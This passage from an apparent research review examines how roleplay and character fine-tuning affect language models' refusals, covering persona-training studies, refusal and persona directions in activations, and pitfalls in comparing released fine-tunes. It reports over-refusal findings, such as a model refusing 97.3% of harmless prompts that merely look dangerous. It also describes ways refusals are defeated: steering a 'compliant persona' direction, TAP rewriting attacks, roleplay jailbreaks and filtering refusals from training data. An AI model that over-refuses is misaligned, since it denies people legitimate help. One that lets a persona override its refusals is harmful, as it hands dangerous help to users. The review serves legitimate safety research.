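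The trained characters were hard to remove. Maiya and colleagues told the models in eight ways to drop any role and answer naturally, then used a classifier to identify which character each reply came from. On average, it still recognised the trained characters more reliably than characters set by a system prompt. In a harder test, the original assistant wrote the first reply and the trained model continued the conversation. The classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen, so the models mostly returned to their trained character.

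Maiya and colleagues give only one example of a harmful request, in which a user asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama replies that it can't help. The sarcastic version jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and recommends legal supplements, and the poetic version responds with lines about rivers carving stone. The researchers count every reply as a refusal and conclude that character training changes manner more than content. That may well be true of these personalities, but one example can't establish it, and the main experiments include no set of harmful requests.

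These models would be well suited to a proper test because each has a known parent and all went through the same training. Someone could give all 33 and their parents the SORRY-Bench requests and compare each model's refusals with how well it stays in character. If stability itself makes a model safer, the steadier models should refuse more whatever their personality, even if they are saboteurs.

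### Does the character's content decide?

Much of this evidence fits the hypothesis that a steady character's effect on safety depends on which character it is. That would explain the results for the Safety Monitor and the evil assistants, and why Zhao and colleagues' Freddy Krueger refused so much less than their Queen Catherine.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea without using any harmful requests in training. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 66 short statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care". It learned to agree with 45 of them, about being conscientious, cooperative and emotionally stable, and to disagree with 21 about malice, flattery and making things up. During training, the researchers disturbed the model's internal state in whatever way was most likely to produce the wrong answer and trained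 it to answer correctly anyway, in effect teaching it to keep the same personality when disturbed.

The model then failed on 2.6% of the harmful requests in test sets it had never seen, down from 6.9%. Le and colleagues also reversed the personality, so that the model agreed with the bad traits and disagreed with the good ones. The reversed model did worse than the original against most kinds of attack, although some of the differences were only a point or two. The clearest difference was on TAP, an automated method that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. TAP succeeded 26% of the time against the original, 6% against the model with good traits and 38% against the reversed one. Since the method and statements were the same, the direction of the traits must explain much of the difference.

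The training prompt told the model that it could refuse questions that went against its values, and supplied wording for the refusal. That sentence could have caused the safety gain. However, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), a later paper on the same method, reports that the gain persisted when the researchers removed the sentence and retrained the model.

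The bigger problem is over-refusal. On a test made of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the model with good traits refused 97.3%. Le and colleagues describe this as better calibrated than a rival method that refused 99.6%, which is generous for a difference of 2.3 percentage points. They give no figure for the original Llama, so we can't tell how much the personality training added. The model still answered 99% of ordinary harmless requests, but it would probably refuse too often to be useful for writing a murder mystery. It may have learned to react to alarming words more than to judge what is harmful.

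Training a model to have good traits might also make its good behaviour harder to undo. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers rewarded for beneficial traits and then fine-tuned on harmful data. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell by 0.31, compared with 0.35 for a copy without the reward training. The advantage was clearer on tests further from the harmful data. But the researchers acknowledge that a lot of reward training of any kind might have the same effect. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) give a stronger reason to doubt that the content of the training explains such resistance. Character training slowed the loss of refusals under later opposing training but did not prevent it, and it slowed the loss about as much when the character's rule against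 harm was left out.

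## How are persona and refusal connected inside a model?

When a model refuses less while playing Freddy Krueger, it may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and comply anyway. Counting refusals can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers can look for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

### Directions

At each layer of a language model, every token has its own list of activations, which contains 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. The list marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2). The difference, (4, 0), is an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one, and researchers call this arrow a direction. A new request at (4, 7) is three quarters of the way along it, and the request's second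 number makes no difference. Researchers can use that position to measure the strength of a signal. They can also push the activations along the arrow and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

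Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. When they strengthened it in Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals over an unclear request. But pushing along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so one direction remains a useful simplification.

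In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the method to personality. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it doesn't. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one using only a description of the trait, then use it to monitor or adjust the trait without retraining. Chen and colleagues found that training can shift a model's character along these vectors, often in unexpected ways.

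### How far a character is from the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the default assistant from the other characters a model can play. They had three models play 275 roles and subtracted the average activations across the roles from the assistant's average. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end of this axis, and ghosts and bards lie towards the other end.

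In one experiment, a model answered a harmless question while playing a role and then received a harmful one. The further its first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often its second was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so this distance accounts for only 15 to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, which fits the hypothesis that the effect of playing a character depends on who the character is.

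Moving a model towards the assistant end made it safer, mostly without adding refusals, so a refusal rate would barely reflect the improvement. When Llama 3.3 70B played an eco-extremist, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses. After it was moved towards the assistant end, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead.

A character set by a prompt may also keep much of the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that breaks activations into separate features to compare Gemma 3 4B as itself, as four characters (including a janitor and a dog) and as the author of a story. Of the features that survived the researchers' filters, the assistant and the characters shared 30, 44 and 24 at three depths in the model, while the assistant and the story author shared only 1, 7 and 4. Training on a lot of fiction might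 therefore take a model further from the assistant than a character card does, but the study tested neither fine-tunes nor harmful requests.

### A compliant persona that suppresses refusal

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested whether a persona can switch refusal off. They found a refusal direction and a "compliant persona" direction in two small chat models, then strengthened the persona while the models responded to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. In some runs, they then removed the persona component, or a random component as a control.

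| Refusal rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona strengthened | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona removed where it was added | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona removed slightly later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Random component removed slightly later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The recovery to 96.8% is less informative than it looks, because removing a component at the point where the researchers had just added it mostly undoes the addition. The later removal is a better test and the fair comparison for the random removal. The later removal still restored most of Llama's refusals, so the persona component seems to be responsible for their loss.

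The persona and refusal directions were close to perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li interpret this as the model still computing the refusal but the persona blocking its expression, rather than simply cancelling the refusal signal. When they added refusal back before the persona, Llama's refusal rate stayed at 2.6%, but adding it afterwards raised the rate to between 43 and 66%.

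The cosine alone doesn't rule out cancellation, because the length of the push also matters. At a cosine of −0.18, a push five times as long as the model's refusal signal would remove 90% of that signal (0.18 × 5 = 0.9). Zhong and Li don't report the length of the push relative to the signal, so cancellation could explain some of the effect.

A more basic limitation is that the persona was inserted late in the model's processing, so it could not change what the model had already worked out about the request. The experiment shows that a late disturbance can stop a refusal that the model has already prepared, but characters may not normally work this way. A character card can influence processing from the first layer, and fine-tuning can change any layer.

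The compliant persona was also unusual because Zhong and Li derived it by contrasting a forthcoming expert with someone who is evasive and refuses to answer. That direction might well affect refusal even if its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is small. They didn't test a pirate direction, for which the same effect would be more surprising.

Models that stopped refusing often still didn't give usable help. Zhong and Li classed 42% of the altered Llama's replies as harmful and 56% as degenerate, which typically means incoherent or off-topic. Their degenerate category covers every reply that neither refuses nor triggers a harm classifier, and it included 26% of the unaltered Qwen's replies, so some degenerate replies were probably sensible and harmless. Even so, GPT-4o rated the harmful detail in the altered Llama's replies at an average of only 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 3.

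### The relation differs between models

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared persona and refusal directions across architectures, the basic designs for how models process text. Llama and Mistral are transformers, which use attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. Mamba and RWKV models instead keep a running summary that they update with each token.

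| Model | Architecture | Cosine between persona and refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Mamba | −0.30 |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | Mamba | −0.30 |
| RWKV-6 | RWKV | −0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | +0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | Transformer | +0.74 |

The two directions partly oppose each other in the first three models and largely agree in the transformers. This difference depends at least partly on where Bosco and Srinivasan measured, so architecture may not be the reason. They took the transformer figures from the running total that each layer adds to, and the others from what a single layer contributes. When they measured the output of attention in the transformers, before it joins the total, the cosines were between −0.11 and +0.17.

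For Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions is −0.18 in one study and +0.65 in the other. The most likely explanation is that the studies define "persona" differently. Bosco and Srinivasan define it as the change in activations when a roleplay jailbreak is added to a harmful request. The jailbreak's wording may itself be alarming enough to strengthen the refusal signal, which would make the two directions agree. Neither cosine can substitute for measuring the character that a roleplay fine-tune actually plays.

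### Is refusal masked or weakened in roleplay fine-tunes?

If Zhong and Li's reading also holds for roleplay fine-tunes, some that seldom refuse may still have an intact refusal signal that the character masks. Refusals should then return when the user removes the character card, without retraining. Users' reports about Cydonia fit this prediction, since one tester met refusals mainly "in assistant contexts". But the card might have the same effect on the model Cydonia was fine-tuned from. The prediction also doesn't apply to fine-tunes such as Pygmalion-2, which descends from a base model and so had no trained refusal for a character to mask.

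Roleplay training may weaken the refusal signal, or the character may mask a signal that is still intact. To distinguish the two, a researcher could find the directions for harm and refusal in the parent model, then measure both signals in the parent and the fine-tune, with and without a character card. The harm signal is clearest at the end of the request, and the refusal signal just before the answer begins. If the fine-tune answers harmful requests even though both signals are as strong as in its parent, the character is probably masking the refusal. A refusal signal that is weak both with and without the card would suggest that the training damaged it.

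*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports very similar measurements on 138 fine-tunes, made by training eight chat models on harmless data such as general instructions, code and mathematics. In 84 of the fine-tunes, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

These 84 fine-tunes still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. At the end of the request, the gap between the two was at least 97% of its original size in all 138 fine-tunes, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the median gap was 38% of its original size in the fine-tunes that refused less and 87% in the others. The harmful requests that a model went on to fulfil had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

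This looks more like a weakened refusal signal than a masked one, because the change was visible by halfway through the layers in five of the eight models, and Zhong and Li place the blocking later. But some of the signal had only changed form. When Cao and colleagues searched for it separately in each fine-tune, instead of using the parent's direction, they recovered 67% of the gap. They don't claim that the smaller gap caused the loss of refusals, and none of their training data was character dialogue.

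Fine-tuning on harmful data may disturb a model's recognition of harm more than fine-tuning on ordinary instructions does. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that training on harmful data rotated harm-related directions by an average of 54 degrees. A roleplay dataset full of characters who enjoy poisoning people might have an effect somewhere between the two, but this is a guess.

The closest evidence on released models comes from Han and Takahashi's safety audit, which also compared refusal directions. Across 19 fine-tunes and one base model, the cosine between the model's refusal direction and that of its official assistant ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, and it was only weakly related to how much the model had deteriorated overall. One small Llama, edited by its maker to remove refusals, still had a cosine of 1.00, so an unchanged direction doesn't show that a model still acts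 on it. The choice of layer and tokens could also shift the cosine by about 0.5.

None of those 20 models is a roleplay fine-tune, and searches found no such measurement on a released one. Cydonia would be a good first candidate, since a researcher could check whether its refusal signal stays strong when a character card is loaded and the refusals stop. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' training on Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine would also be worthwhile. If the Krueger copy's refusal signal were as strong as the Catherine copy's, masking would better explain the gap in their refusal rates.

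## What can comparisons of released models show about cause?

A researcher could score a few hundred released models for coherence and refusals within weeks. Even if the models that play characters better turned out to refuse less, this would not show that learning to play characters had weakened their refusals, because the makers chose each model's training and many of them wanted fewer refusals anyway.

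### What a natural experiment needs

In a natural experiment, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how the outcome would have turned out without it. Let R(1) be the refusal rate of a model trained on roleplay. Let R(0) be the rate the same model would have had if its maker had left out the roleplay data and changed nothing else. The effect of the roleplay data is R(1) − R(0), but nobody can observe both for one release. Someone who compares roleplay models with other fine-tunes measures

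effect + (average R(0) of the roleplay models − average R(0) of the other fine-tunes).

The part in brackets is bias. It was small in Snow's London, because the two companies' customers would have died at about the same rate if they had drunk the same water. With fine-tunes, it could be most of the difference. Suppose roleplay models refuse 40% of harmful requests and other fine-tunes refuse 70%. If the makers of the roleplay models also deleted refusals from their data, and their models would have refused 45% without any roleplay, then the bias is −25 points and roleplay accounts for only 5 of the 30 points.

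Comparing each fine-tune with its parent only partly isolates the effect of roleplay training. R(0) describes the model after every step of the maker's recipe except adding roleplay, but the parent has been through none of those steps. ΔR therefore measures the effect of the whole recipe, including any step meant to remove refusals.

### How the maker's aim can reverse a pattern

PygmalionAI changed its dataset both to liven up its characters and to get rid of refusals, and Soulkyn's leaderboard rewards both. Makers like these could produce models that act well and refuse little even if neither property affected the other. They could even hide a relationship that runs the other way, as in this invented example:

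| Maker's aim | Coherence | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | 75 | 5% |
| Remove refusals | 85 | 15% |
| Something else | 55 | 65% |
| Something else | 65 | 75% |

Within each group, the more coherent model refuses more. But across all four models, the correlation between coherence and refusal is −0.81, and the best-fitting line shows refusal falling 22 points for every 10-point rise in coherence. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs here because the makers who remove refusals also make the more coherent models, perhaps because they are the most dedicated hobbyists.

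The remedy is to compare models whose makers had the same aim, but this requires knowing what they aimed for. The "uncensored" label is a poor guide to that aim if makers add it after seeing the results. Suppose roleplay training weakened refusals and makers called the models that refused least "uncensored". Comparing only models with the same label would then mean comparing models with similar refusal rates, which would hide much of the effect.

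### Parents and undisclosed data

Heretic's users counted about 27 more refusals for Stheno than for Cydonia. But Stheno descends from Llama 3.1 and Cydonia probably from a Mistral model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an early Mistral assistant complied far more often than a small Llama 3 one. The tested assistants are older relatives of the two parents, but their results suggest that the gap could have nothing to do with either model's roleplay training.

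Researchers often can't find out how a parent model learned to refuse requests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on openness, gave eight companies zero on all five training-data indicators.

Causes are even harder to identify for fine-tunes. According to 10a Labs, SicariusSicariiStuff, who made Negative LLAMA 70B, has since January 2024 been training models on data with the refusals filtered out. If Negative LLAMA is one of these models, it might refuse less because its training data lacked refusals rather than because of the darker stories in that data.

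Most makers don't publish enough to settle such questions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of all models on Hugging Face in August 2025, about 7% listed a training dataset in their metadata and about 30% named a base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts downloads instead, which gives popular models more weight. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

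| What the researchers counted | Share with disclosed training data |
|---|---|
| 1.92 million Hugging Face models (Jewitt and colleagues) | 7% |
| 159,000 Hugging Face models (a study cited by Liu and colleagues) | 14% |
| 2,688 derivatives of four small models (Han and Takahashi) | At least 13% |
| 3,353 derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B (Han and Takahashi) | At least 24% |
| Downloads in 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | 39% |

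The "at least" is needed because Han and Takahashi ran their language model only on pages that passed a keyword search. None of these figures covers roleplay fine-tunes separately. Even a named dataset may not show what a model was trained on, since its maker can filter the data first.

### Merges and other relatives

Mythalion is a blend of Pygmalion-2 and MythoMax, so anyone who treats the three as separate pieces of evidence counts some of the same parameters twice. Ordinary fine-tunes of one parent have a milder form of the problem. If models come in families of m members, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family, then n models carry about as much information as

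n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. With 100 models in five families of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 100/10.5, or fewer than ten.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compares metadata, such as licence, language and task, across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Related models were more alike than random pairs, and two fine-tunes of one parent were on average more like each other than like the parent. This isn't direct evidence about refusals, but it suggests that makers tend to change a parent in similar directions. If so, twenty similar values of ΔR from one family would be much weaker evidence than twenty independent values.

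Laufer and colleagues left merges out of that comparison because a merge has several parents. When a maker doesn't declare a model's parents, a program called PhyloLM might help. It gives models the same snippets of text and estimates how closely related they are from the first four characters of their continuations (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026). But roleplay training changes how a model starts its replies, so PhyloLM could misplace the models this report covers.

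### Templates and compression

A tester can create a difference between two models just by running them differently, as Xie and colleagues' results without chat templates showed. Compression had looked less worrying, but newer evidence suggests its effect depends on the particular compressed copy.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compressed three small models and gave each copy the same prompts as the original. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% in a common 4-bit format. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. But a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B produced harmful content more often than the original when the first few words of a compliant reply were already written for it.

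Comparing a 4-bit fine-tune with a 4-bit copy of its parent may therefore not cancel out the effect of rounding, because the shift came from the specific pattern of rounding, which will differ between the two models. Kaya recommends 8-bit copies where memory allows. None of the 8-bit copies shifted the overall rate significantly, although they changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of individual prompts.

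Quantization may not have shifted the older UGI scores much. The tests described in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions* used a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M, and Kaya found no significant shift with that format in either of the two models tested.

### Which models reach a leaderboard

Makers usually try several versions of a model and release the one they like best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines how this affects rankings. It cites a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release and published the best.

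Suppose a maker has ten equally good candidates and a coherence test with a random error of about 3 points. If the errors are independent, the top-scoring candidate will score an average of 4.6 points above its true level. Candidates from one recipe tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces this boost to about 1.5 points if the correlation between their errors is 0.9. In one family of Qwen fine-tunes, Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.90 across all the questions, but 0.46 for a score that gave each test equal weight, as the leaderboard does. At 0.46, the boost would be 3.4 points.

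Small gaps on leaderboards are unreliable even without this. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a general ranking of open models. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better. A study of coherence could remove the boost by scoring the released models again on fresh prompts.

Testing on fresh prompts can't remove a false correlation created by the choice of which models to release. For example, makers might start with 100 candidates, 25 in each combination of good or poor acting and frequent or rare refusals. They discard the 25 that act poorly and refuse often, since no hobbyist would want them. Among the remaining 75, half of the good actors refuse often and none of the poor actors do. Good acting now appears to go with frequent refusal, though the two were unrelated among the original candidates. This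 bias is in the opposite direction from the one created by the makers' aims in the earlier example, and nobody knows which is larger.

### Better comparisons

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent is the obvious starting point because it removes the parent's own level of safety training from the result. But the difference still includes the effects of the rest of the fine-tuning recipe, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that its sign can depend on the choice of requests.

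When comparing many models at once, researchers can group them by ancestry. Linguists do the same with languages, since French and Spanish share features because both come from Latin. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes statistical models that give each language a family component and a component of its own, and they fit the data far better than models that treat every language as independent. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, studied how abilities such as problem-solving and mathematics depend on one another. They analysed more than 1,500 models and treated the base model as a common confounder. For refusals, the simplest version would be

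R = a<sub>parent</sub> + bC + error,

where each parent has its own starting level a and b is the change in refusal rate per point of coherence C. This doesn't deal with the maker's aim. If all four models in the reversal example had the same parent, grouping by parent would leave the correlation at −0.81.

Comparing successive versions of one recipe holds the maker constant, and often the parent model too. TheDrummer's notes on Cydonia would be a good place to start, because TheDrummer says there which versions were meant to refuse less and which were meant to be more creative. However, the series moved from a 22-billion-parameter parent to a 24-billion-parameter one, so only versions with parents of the same size are comparable. A maker may also change several parts of the recipe at once, or respond to complaints about refusals in the last version.

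A harmless fine-tune of equal size shows how much of a change comes from training on anything at all. Fraser and colleagues did this by training a model on its own answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of Ibrahim and colleagues' study, shows why such a control matters. The table gives the number of refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama before training and after training in a warm or a cold style:

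| Questions | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,675 about disinformation | 67 | 12 | 6 |
| 14,000 from medical exams | 633 | 50 | 710 |

Refusals of the disinformation questions fell in both the warm and cold versions, and fell further in the cold one, so something the two kinds of training had in common is a more likely explanation than warmth. On the medical questions, only the warm version refused less. Without the cold version, a reader might have attributed both drops to warmth. The counts come from a phrase search, which may miscount refusals. Coldness is also a personality, so a version trained on a neutral style would have been a better control.

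The control has to match the training method as well as the amount of data, because Cao and colleagues found that full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did on the same model. One control run isn't enough. Kaya made six random changes to Llama 3.2 3B's parameters, each as large as the rounding error. The resulting shifts in compliance ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points and averaged close to zero, so a researcher who had made only one change could have concluded that such changes raise compliance or that they lower it. Nobody can build a matching control for a released model if its maker hasn't disclosed how it was trained.

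### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by making the fine-tunes themselves and separately varying the ingredients that hobbyists tend to mix. They could choose ten kind characters and ten villains and prepare two datasets for each. Both would contain the same harmless conversations. One would add scenes in which the character refuses a harmful request while staying in role. The other would add harmless scenes of the same length instead, with none in which the character complies, because that would be a third kind of training. Two further datasets would answer the same questions plainly with no character, one with refusals and one without.

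That makes 42 datasets, or 252 training runs with three parent models and two random seeds. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tunes, and Zhao and colleagues trained 95 characters in a single experiment, so 252 runs would be a larger project but not an unreasonable one, particularly with LoRA. Fraser and colleagues ran all their open-model experiments on A100 data-centre graphics cards.

On a limited budget, adding characters is more useful than adding seeds, because Zhao and colleagues' characters differed far more from one another than repeated runs usually do. Suppose refusal rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points among villains and the same among kind characters. The difference between the two groups' average rates would then have a margin of error of about 26 points with four characters in each group, and about 14 points with ten.

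Every model should use its parent's chat template and the same precision. The researchers would count refusals on SORRY-Bench and over-refusals on XSTest, both with and without the character card, and read a sample of replies for in-character refusals. They would score fidelity, repeatability and persistence separately, using only harmless prompts, so that the scoring can't create a trade-off. Suppose the average refusal rates came out like this:

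| Training data | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 85% | 95% |
| Kind characters | 84% | 95% |
| Villains | 50% | 92% |

In this invented result, playing a villain lowers the score by 35 points when the training data contain no refusals but by only 3 when they do, while playing a kind character barely lowers it. The next step would be to check how faithfully the models play the villains. If fidelity were the same with and without refusals in the data, makers could have convincing villains that refuse. If it dropped from 80 to 60 when refusals were added, fidelity and refusal would compete. If villains trained with refusals instead still refused only about half the time, the character itself would matter more than the missing refusal examples.

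This design couldn't show whether a change in coherence caused a change in refusals, because researchers can assign training data but not coherence. They would learn only how character data affect each. Zhong and Li's method of switching a persona on and off inside a model comes closer to testing the causal link.

### What released models are still good for

Comparisons of released models can be useful even if they can't establish cause. They can't show how large the average effect of roleplay training is, but the way makers choose and select models matters much less for other questions.

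Comparisons of released models can show whether a combination of properties is possible. For example, a single model that plays characters well and hasn't given up most of its refusals would show that the two are compatible, however unusual the model is and whatever its maker intended. Cydonia 24B v4.3 is a promising candidate, but it still needs a proper coherence score and a person to read its refusals. One such model wouldn't show what usually happens.

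Hobbyists also try things that few researchers would, such as the hundreds of mixing ratios in MythoMax. A controlled study might use one recipe on three parent models. If its result also held across dozens of released models with very different recipes, that would be a good reason to think the result didn't depend on the study's setup.

Released models also have users, unlike most laboratory copies. An auditor who wants to know how often popular roleplay models give dangerous help can test them in the compressed formats people download, with ordinary character cards. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the roleplay data, the parent model or the maker's filtering caused the result. The cause matters when someone wants to change that result, for instance by asking makers to put refusals back into their data.
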